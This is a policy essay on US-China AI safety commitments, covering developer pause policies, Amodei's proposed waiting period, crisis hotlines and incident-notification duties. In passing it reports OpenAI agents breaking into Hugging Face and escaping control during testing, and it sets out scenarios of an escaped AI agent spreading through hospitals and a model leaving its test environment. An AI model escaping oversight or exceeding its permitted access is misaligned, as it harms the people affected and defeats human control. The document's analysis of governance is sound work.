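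OpenAI stopped some of its work at a real cost, although no law or agreement with competitors forced it to. This is evidence that a short pause can be worthwhile for a company acting alone. But a rule is a weak commitment if the developer can rewrite it in the same month that it becomes inconvenient. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would catch dangers earlier than a test before release, but could also leave expensive chips idle mid-run.

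A government should find it easier than a company to accept these costs. If OpenAI withholds a model and its customers move to Anthropic, OpenAI loses money but the United States does not. Suppose a delay costs a developer $3 billion, of which $2 billion goes to other American companies. The country loses $1 billion. If an accident would cost $40 billion, the delay is worthwhile for the country if it lowers the chance of the accident by at least 2.5 percentage points. A developer that bore the whole cost of the accident would need a reduction of 7.5 points, and one that expected to pay only part would need more. American companies fear each other as much as they fear Chinese competitors, and a rule that binds all American companies removes the domestic part of the problem.

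### What developers promise if a competitor goes ahead

The leading American developers have each considered what to do if a competitor skips the precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended some precautions for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers took similar ones.

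Anthropic used to be stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, from 2023, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates plans it expects to carry out "regardless of what any other company does" from recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

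Anthropic's own plans are mostly to gather information and keep existing protections. It will assess how its models behave, log its important development work and check the logs for security threats, publish Risk Reports, and maintain its current safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendations describe results that developers should achieve. For example, when AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require far better security than companies have now.

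Some promises fall between the two and depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Anthropic's position | Competitors' precautions | What Anthropic has committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | Any | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
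| Not clearly ahead | Strong at every competitor with such a model | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak at one or more of them | No commitment to delay |

The bottom row covers a rival that defects. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments do not cover. It has not promised one because, it argues, if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. The top row fits the earlier result that a large lead can make it worthwhile to pause alone.

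Anthropic has thus divided its duties roughly as the inequality implies. It will test and report whatever others do, but in a close race it will promise a long delay only if the others are careful too. This is better evidence than a diplomat's opinion, because the company has billions of dollars at stake. The evidence isn't neutral, though, because a company has a strong incentive to make its most expensive duties depend on what others do, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

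### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for a rule that would bind all American developers. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

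The speed limit would be a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to stop AI systems from building successive generations of AI faster than people can understand what is happening. Since the rule restricts only this use, a company could in principle sell the model during the wait.

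Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version by itself, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants for everyone. It also delayed a large training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) concluded that he should have written 85 instead of 50.

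Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time such waits would buy.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

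These figures come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an article for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays for superintelligence, with 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait. They used the same group's model, so their work is not an independent check. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Delaying one training run has even less effect if all other research continues.

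Suppose the United States adopted the longer wait, China did not, and the American lead was six months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up more than half of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a follower that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports stricter controls on chip exports. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. On either view, a wait of two or three months is near the limit of what the United States could sensibly promise by itself,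 while the tests are well within it.

### How well companies have kept earlier promises

The companies that would have to carry out a testing pledge have a mixed record. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to test their models before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on safety, all scored at least 60 percent. The average score for protecting model files from theft was 17 percent.

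The researchers could score only public information, so a company with a low score may have done something without disclosing it. This probably matters most for security, where companies have good reasons for secrecy. But the White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises, and the wording was often so vague that it was hard to say what would count as keeping them.

Companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit and to let internal and external teams test their models for severe threats. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a careless competitor. However, each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it publicly explains why, so it can loosen its rules without clearly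 breaking its word.

September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on paper. Under it, developers should have internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms similarly. Two signatories have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and in November OpenAI started a trial with four outside organisations, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

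Much less is known about how Chinese companies have behaved. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about risks. Through 2025, most published far less than the leading American developers about tests for catastrophic abilities. DeepSeek was a partial exception because it included safety results with its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. In China too, a company's silence is poor evidence that it broke its commitments, but it gives American officials little reason to believe that the company runs such tests.

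### Who tests models for the two governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for testing models for dangerous abilities in the United States. It does this under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 it also evaluated several DeepSeek models and found that attackers could hijack them much more easily than comparable American models. It did not need China's permission because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. American officials can learn from such tests what a released Chinese model can do, but not whether anyone in China tested it before its release.

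China divides the work among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, requires developers to register public AI services and assess their security, but the regulator concentrates on prohibited content. State-backed institutes do more work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded earlier that year, brings together several such institutes and represents them abroad. American officials who want to compare methods may therefore have to deal with more than one Chinese body.

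The US government would find it hard to guarantee that its companies kept a testing pledge. Several states require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. Amodei wanted Trump's executive order on AI to make tests for the main catastrophic risks compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants stronger public institutions that can test models before release. China's government already has more power over its companies because its regulator can refuse to register a service. That power is less useful when a developer keeps a model for its own research, and OpenAI's accident involved such a model.

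## Crisis hotlines

A crisis hotline is usually worth keeping even if the rival never answers, because one end of the line costs little and a government can still use it to send messages. A hotline does depend on the rival more than a commitment like testing one's own models, since the United States can't hold a conversation with China over the line unless China answers.

### What a hotline consists of

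A hotline consists mostly of staff and rules. The two governments need a secure link that outsiders can neither read nor imitate. Each must name an office to receive messages and staff it day and night. The officer on duty needs permission to acknowledge a message and to wake someone who can act on it. Translators must be available, and operators should test the link routinely to find faults before a crisis. Both governments also need a shared understanding of when to use the hotline.

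A hotline does not oblige either side to disclose anything. The 1963 memorandum that set up the line between Washington and Moscow required each government to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. It did not require either government to reply or to tell the truth. A separate pledge covers what a government must report.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats an AI incident channel between the United States and China as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and may prevent accidental escalation. Lonergan points out that the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them. The United States therefore could not hand China a lead by complying with it, as it could by complying with a compute cap.

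### What one end of the line costs and earns

Staffing one hotline post day and night takes about five people. If the American end had six posts, it would need 30 people, who would cost $7.5 million a year at $250,000 each. Equipment and testing might bring the total to $10 million a year. If a crisis that began with a misunderstanding would cost $100 billion, the hotline would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of such a crisis by 0.01 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but even if the hotline cost ten times as much, it would need to lower that chance by only 0.1 points.

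A hotline keeps some of its benefit even if China breaks the pledge. If China declines American calls but still reads written messages, the United States can explain what its forces or agencies are about to do, which may keep China from misreading those actions even if nobody replies. This is one reason to prefer text to voice, and another is that AI can now imitate voices well.

China might also call Washington even after ignoring Washington's calls. If an escaped American model hit Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials would want to know whether the United States was attacking them, and American officials would badly want them to reach someone who could answer. The benefit disappears only if China never connects its end. The pledge would then fail the test, but by at most $10 million a year, which is a small price for the chance that China changes its mind.

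A hotline could harm the United States if officials believed a false message or put off a decision while waiting for an answer. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officials privately assured President John F. Kennedy that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. American spy planes then photographed offensive missiles there. American agencies can largely avoid both dangers by checking messages against their own evidence and continuing to defend their networks while they wait.

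### Washington and Moscow

The Cuban crisis also showed how slowly the two leaders could exchange messages. The Americans took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that opened in August 1963 was a pair of teleprinters, though many people picture a red telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio route through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Operators exchanged test messages every hour.

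The Washington–Moscow hotline was first used in earnest on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled learning that morning that the American end stopped at the Pentagon, and he had to order staff to connect it to the White House. The line had been tested hourly for four years, but the tests had evidently not covered that connection.

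On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 people. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, which Soviet commanders could have mistaken for the start of an intervention against Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin over the link that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to the Egyptian president. Two days later, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting in Syria. Johnson moved ships closer to Syria and replied that he was pressing Israel for a ceasefire, which took hold that day. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages during the war.

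Johnson's message about the *Liberty* is better evidence that hotlines work than the ceasefire is, because the message explained a military movement while the aircraft were still in the air. It would have been useful even if Kosygin had not replied. The ceasefire is harder to credit to the hotline, since diplomats at the United Nations were also working on it.

### Calls that China did not take

American officials have had less success reaching Beijing in a crisis. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The two governments had agreed on a direct line between their presidents only the year before.

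On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials by telephone. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Prueher delivered a carefully worded letter of regret.

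In 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries opened their own secure telephone line, and in 2015 they added rules for using it to notify each other of a military crisis. Officials usually arranged calls in advance, so it served more for scheduled talks than for urgent warnings. Its hardest public test came on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined.

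China has also answered some calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and Li took the call. Beijing seems more willing to talk when the caller offers reassurance than when China has just suffered an injury or an embarrassment, though there are too few cases to establish a rule. None of the unanswered calls led to fighting, but in each case diplomats had days to repair the damage. They might not have that long in a crisis involving a fast-moving AI agent.

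### Why answering can look like a concession

Five days after the shootdown, China's Defence Ministry explained why it had declined the 2023 call. Its spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. On this view, communication is part of a working relationship, and the side that has done wrong should first put things right. A few months later, China refused a meeting with Austin while the United States kept sanctions on Wei's successor, Li Shangfu.

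Chinese analysts also argue that if a hotline makes military encounters near China's coast safer, it makes it easier for the United States to keep operating there. Some critics compare this to giving a seat belt to a driver who speeds. The argument is stronger than Americans tend to admit. American ships and aircraft often operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's, so the two countries do not benefit equally from a line for military encounters.

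American officials and scholars tend to see China's silence as leverage. Beijing knows that Washington wants to talk, so it can punish the United States by refusing, and uncertainty about its response may make American commanders more cautious. Others blame the chain of command. China's defence minister does not command its forces, and a duty officer who spoke before the Communist Party's leaders had settled on a position would be taking a serious personal risk. If the second explanation is right, China would often be slow to answer even when it wanted to.

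The two militaries met again in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 and described the talks differently. The American side stressed practical measures and quick communication, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese Defence Ministry tied better communication to carrying out what the two presidents have agreed, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). China still appears to see military contact as a product of good relations.

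Washington can also be slow. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign their memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. By mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were holding up the talks, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026).

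An AI hotline may suit Beijing better than a military one, because an escaped AI agent could come from either country and hurt both. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only an acknowledgement of shared vulnerabilities, not strategic trust. But a call can still sound like an accusation. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of maliciously copying the output of American models, and China called the charge groundless. If the first message on the hotline said that a Chinese model was attacking American hospitals, officials in Beijing might hear another such charge. A message that described the attack and asked for help would give them less reason to stay silent.

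### What the AI incident channel still lacks

Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September as a way to give notice of AI incidents that threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. Lonergan quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Straits Times reported that on 10 November Bessent called it a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

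In mid-November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government has defined an incident or announced how quickly the other must acknowledge a message. The 1963 link had no threshold or deadline either, but it connected two leaders who could recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition. Engineers at a company will probably be the first to notice an AI incident, hours before any leader hears of it.

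The channel's usefulness also depends on which offices it connects. Bessent and He Lifeng handle trade, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first AI dialogue, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. If the channel ends in an economic ministry, someone will have to pass each alert to cyber defenders and military commanders, much as McNamara's staff had to extend the Moscow link to the White House.

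The trigger for using the hotline may also have a gap. EconoTimes describes a line for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. When an attack first appears, both governments may be unsure whose model is involved, so each could read the trigger strictly and decide it has nothing to report.

Specialists have proposed ways to fill these gaps.

- **Regular contact.** Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe their own groundwork for official talks, which involved testing ideas and building relationships in Shanghai and Beijing. Kelly works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and Beall heads the AI Policy Network. In September Kelly's institute called for a "habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, in the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis*.
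- **Agreed procedures.** Sun wants named contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) similarly asks the governments to agree on how to define an urgent safety concern. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists EconoTimes summarises, adds that they need a common understanding of how to respond. Otherwise one side could misread a technical fault as an attack.
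- **A standing body.** Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups. It would write shared definitions and notification procedures, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt the 2008 defence line to military AI.
- **Companies on the line.** Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacks private-sector involvement. He thinks the channel is within easy reach but doubts whether the two sides will use it well.

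Regular contact is probably the most valuable of these because it addresses Beijing's reluctance to answer. If technicians exchange a test message every day, acknowledging a message during a crisis becomes less of a political act. But regular contact offers no guarantee, because China could suspend it. Godek and Elmgren take as a model the two countries' maritime military talks, which began under a 1998 agreement. China cancelled a round of those talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. China might not cancel a technical desk's meetings if neither government announced them, since cancelling them would send no public signal.

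### Twelve hours with an agent of unknown origin

Suppose an AI agent starts spreading through American hospitals and ports at 3 p.m. Washington time on a Friday in January, 4 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. It controls 500 computers, and the number doubles every hour. Neither government knows that a criminal group in a third country released the agent and then lost control of it. American analysts can see that it runs a modified Chinese open-weight model and gets much of its computing power from a rented data centre in China.

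That evidence points to China less strongly than it seems to. The attackers could have downloaded the model anywhere, and a text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that AI is lowering the barriers to sophisticated cyberattacks, so there are more possible suspects. An investigator who went by the nationality of the models would also have misunderstood what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, Roytburg reports, so it turned to an open Chinese one.

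In both versions below, American defenders block what traffic they can. Cutting off the data centre triples the time the agent needs to double.

| Hours after detection | China answers | China does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The United States sends a short text with samples of the code, the addresses of the Chinese servers and a request for help. | The United States sends the same text. |
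| 2 | 2,000 computers. The duty officer in Beijing acknowledges the message and does not yet know who rented the servers. | 2,000 computers. American officials also try the embassy and the defence line. |
| 4 | 8,000 computers. Chinese officials get the data centre to cut off the servers. | 8,000 computers. Some American officials take the silence for guilt. Others point out that it is early on a Saturday. |
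| 8 | About 20,000 computers. China reports infections in its own ports, and the two sides compare evidence. | 128,000 computers. The United States decides to disable the servers itself and sends a second text explaining which machines it will disrupt and why. |
| 9 | Chinese investigators trace the payment for the servers to a third country. | 256,000 computers. American operators knock the servers offline. |
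| 12 | About 51,000 computers. | 512,000 computers. Chinese commanders see an American attack on a Chinese data centre. |

In this example, an answer reduces the number of infected computers tenfold, mostly because China can switch off the servers five hours earlier. It also avoids the American operation inside China, which could do more harm than the agent. If nobody answers, the second text is the only hotline message that can help, because it gives Chinese commanders an innocent explanation for the operation before they see its effects. The United States could send the same explanation through an embassy, but on a Saturday morning that might take hours.

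A false answer could be worse than silence. Suppose China replied at hour 2 that it had cut off the servers when it had not, and American defenders relaxed for three hours. At this rate of growth, the number of infected computers would multiply by eight in that time. The defenders could catch the lie sooner by checking whether traffic from those servers had stopped.

Washington should therefore never wait for Beijing before blocking the agent at home, but an operation against Chinese servers is worth delaying for a reply. It is difficult to judge how long to delay when the channel has no agreed response time. At 5 a.m. on a Saturday, an hour of silence may mean only that the right official is asleep. If both governments had promised to acknowledge every message within 30 minutes, and had done so in every weekly test, Washington could conclude from the same silence that the line had broken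 or that somebody in Beijing had decided not to reply.

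## Telling the other side about serious AI incidents

A notification duty would require each government to tell the other about serious AI incidents, whereas a hotline leaves that choice to them. The duty is a greater burden than a hotline, and whether it is worth keeping if the rival defects depends mostly on which incidents it covers.

### The parts of a notification duty

Negotiators would have to settle the trigger, the deadline, the content of a notice, who receives it and what follows.

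The trigger determines which incidents a government reports. Xiao proposes that the two governments communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant cyber events involving AI, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities. This list is broad because researchers often see unexpected behaviour in new models. A narrower trigger would cover only incidents that have harmed or will probably harm the other country, or that could look like a deliberate attack on it.

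A rule that required notification only after actual harm would leave out some dangerous near misses. In spring 2026, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because an intelligence report included a chatbot's false claim that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. According to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake.

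The two countries describe AI risks in similar terms. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. That should help with drafting a commitment to report incidents, though the researchers collected the documents in April 2024. The two governments would also still have to decide how serious a failure must be before one tells the other, which agreeing that unreliable systems are a risk doesn't settle.

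A reporting deadline needs a clear starting point, because an engineer may notice something odd weeks before anyone understands it, and "24 hours after discovery" could then mean very different dates. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest that where a fast report would interfere with fixing the problem, the law should provide for a simple notice first and the details later. They were writing about American law, but the same arrangement would suit an agreement between two governments.

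The first notice could be very short. The receiving country needs to know which systems the incident affects, when it began, whether it is still going on and what its own defenders can do, but not why the model misbehaved. The notice should go to an office that can reach both engineers and senior officials because, as Xiao points out, companies and universities hold most of the expertise while governments hold the authority. Afterwards the sender would have to provide updates, answer questions and submit a closing report, since otherwise a government could comply by sending one vague sentence.

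### What a notice gives away

Notifying a rival about an AI incident can give away a government's secrets. Arnold and Llerena list what American officials should ask after an incident, including how hard it was for the model to get past its controls, which safeguards the developer had removed and how quickly staff noticed. A rival's intelligence service would ask much the same questions, and the answers would reveal how capable the model is and how well the developer protects it.

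Notices about military mistakes could also expose intelligence sources. To explain the near-boarding properly, Washington would have had to tell Beijing why it was watching that ship and how its analysts used AI.

The receiver could also use a notice against the sender. Xiao recalls that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. On the American side, Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after a dispute over copied models. An official in either capital could reasonably fear that an honest report would be used to justify the next ban. Both governments also keep some software flaws secret for their own hackers to use, so a notice describing an unrepaired flaw might help an attacker before it helped a defender.

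### Three incidents and a silent rival

Suppose China has promised to report incidents and never does. The figures below are illustrative and apply to one American report of each type.

| | Will cross the border anyway | Contained at home | Reveals a new capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain (b) | $200m | $10m | $20m |
| Compliance cost (c) | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Exposure (x) | $50m | $30m | $500m |
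| Net result of reporting | +$149m | −$21m | −$481m |

In the first incident, an American agent is spreading towards Chinese ports. If China works out by itself where the agent came from, there is a 2 percent chance that it will assume an attack and retaliate, at a cost to the United States of $20 billion. A prompt notice halves that chance, which saves the United States an expected $200 million (0.01 × $20 billion). The notice reveals little, because Chinese investigators will soon have copies of the agent on their own machines. The benefit doesn't depend on whether China replies or has reported its own incidents.

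In the second case, a model gets out of a test environment but never leaves the company's network. Telling China might help a Chinese laboratory avoid a similar accident. If that lowered the chance of a $10 billion accident spilling over into the United States by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth $10 million. The United States would get this benefit even if China reported nothing in return, because China could still learn from the American report. But the benefit is too small to make up for revealing a weakness in an American laboratory.

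In the third case, an American company finds that its new model can do something no earlier model could, such as discover a whole class of software flaws. A warning would help Chinese defenders secure their computers, leaving criminals fewer to hijack and use against Americans. But China would also learn that the ability is attainable and roughly where to look for it. The harm to the United States would far outweigh the benefit, so reporting would not be worthwhile if China did not reciprocate.

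The first incident passes the test because China is certain to find out about it. If the probability of that were p, the gain from reporting would be $200 million × p, and reporting would be worthwhile only if p were above 51/200, or about one in four. The real threshold would be higher, because a notice reveals more if China would not otherwise have found out. An official who thinks an incident will stay hidden therefore has a reason not to report it, and officials often overestimate the chance that an incident will stay hidden.

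A broad duty to notify could lose money even if it included the valuable notices. With these figures, notices about eight contained incidents a year would cancel the gain from a notice about one that crossed the border. California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state's attorney general of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Many of these may have been trivial, and a duty that covered them all would produce mostly notices that lose money.

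Negotiators could make some of these commitments worth keeping by asking for less information. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting companies combine and anonymise reports to their own governments. If the United States sent China a yearly summary that named no companies or models, the exposure from each contained incident might fall from $30 million to $5 million, and reporting would have a net benefit of $4 million. Leaving out details doesn't help with a new capability, because its existence is the secret.

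### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that requires them to notify each other of a narrow set of events. Each must immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Any missile launch that will go beyond a country's own territory in the other's direction must be announced in advance. Urgent messages go over the hotline, and there are no inspections.

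The agreement's publicly known record is mixed. In November 1979, American warning computers mistakenly displayed a large Soviet attack. The Soviet government appears to have heard about it from the press, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported American missiles, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Neither government is known to have volunteered the information, though lawyers could argue about whether either false alarm met the agreement's conditions.

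In October 1986, by contrast, an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Ronald Reagan within about a day. The Soviet Union could hardly have hidden the accident so close to the American coast. Three cases are weak evidence, but both governments behaved as the figures above would lead us to expect. They reported the accident that the other side would see and kept quiet about the ones it might miss.

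Gorbachev had also just learned the danger of staying silent about an accident. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Moscow announced nothing abroad until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China later joined. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The country responsible must notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add the likely cause, the weather, measurements and protective steps as these become available. Each country keeps a contact point and must answer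 requests for more information. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident. Scientists later concluded that the most likely source was in Russia's southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to report never applied.

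The 2005 International Health Regulations define in more detail when a government must report an outbreak. The government considers whether the outbreak is serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, and likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports. It did so on 1 January 2020, after its staff saw a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. Chinese officials replied two days later.

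South Africa complied quickly, reporting a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron, to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain, the European Union, the United States and others responded within days by restricting travel from southern Africa. The South African foreign ministry called this "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken before the announcement. Britain and the United States lifted their bans in December, by which time Omicron was spreading fast in both countries.

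The Regulations already had a clause against this, which requires governments that add travel restrictions to base them on scientific evidence and give the WHO their reasons. It did not protect South Africa, and a similar clause in an AI agreement would offer little protection against a rival that breaks its word, which is the case considered here. Limiting the content of the notice protects the sender more reliably.

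South Africa suffered heavily for reporting Omicron, which others would probably have found within days anyway because the variant was already in Europe. The same could happen with an AI incident about to cross the border if China answered a notice with sanctions. In the illustrative case, silence would become the better choice only if exposure reached almost $200 million, four times the estimate.

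### What developers and operators must report at home

A government can tell its rival only about the incidents it knows of, and most of the information about them starts inside companies. Several domestic rules already require companies to report some of it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm linked to a frontier model, or dangerous deception of its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office |
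| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or infrastructure, or a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European AI Office |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, since November 2025 | Cyber incidents above set thresholds, such as a leak of a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or provincial internet regulators |

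These rules make a bilateral duty easier to comply with because someone is already collecting the facts. The European code asks for updates at least every four weeks, and China requires a summary within 30 days of an incident's end, so some follow-up reporting is already expected too. American state reports contain much less, and Arnold and Llerena say they need little more than a date and a short summary.

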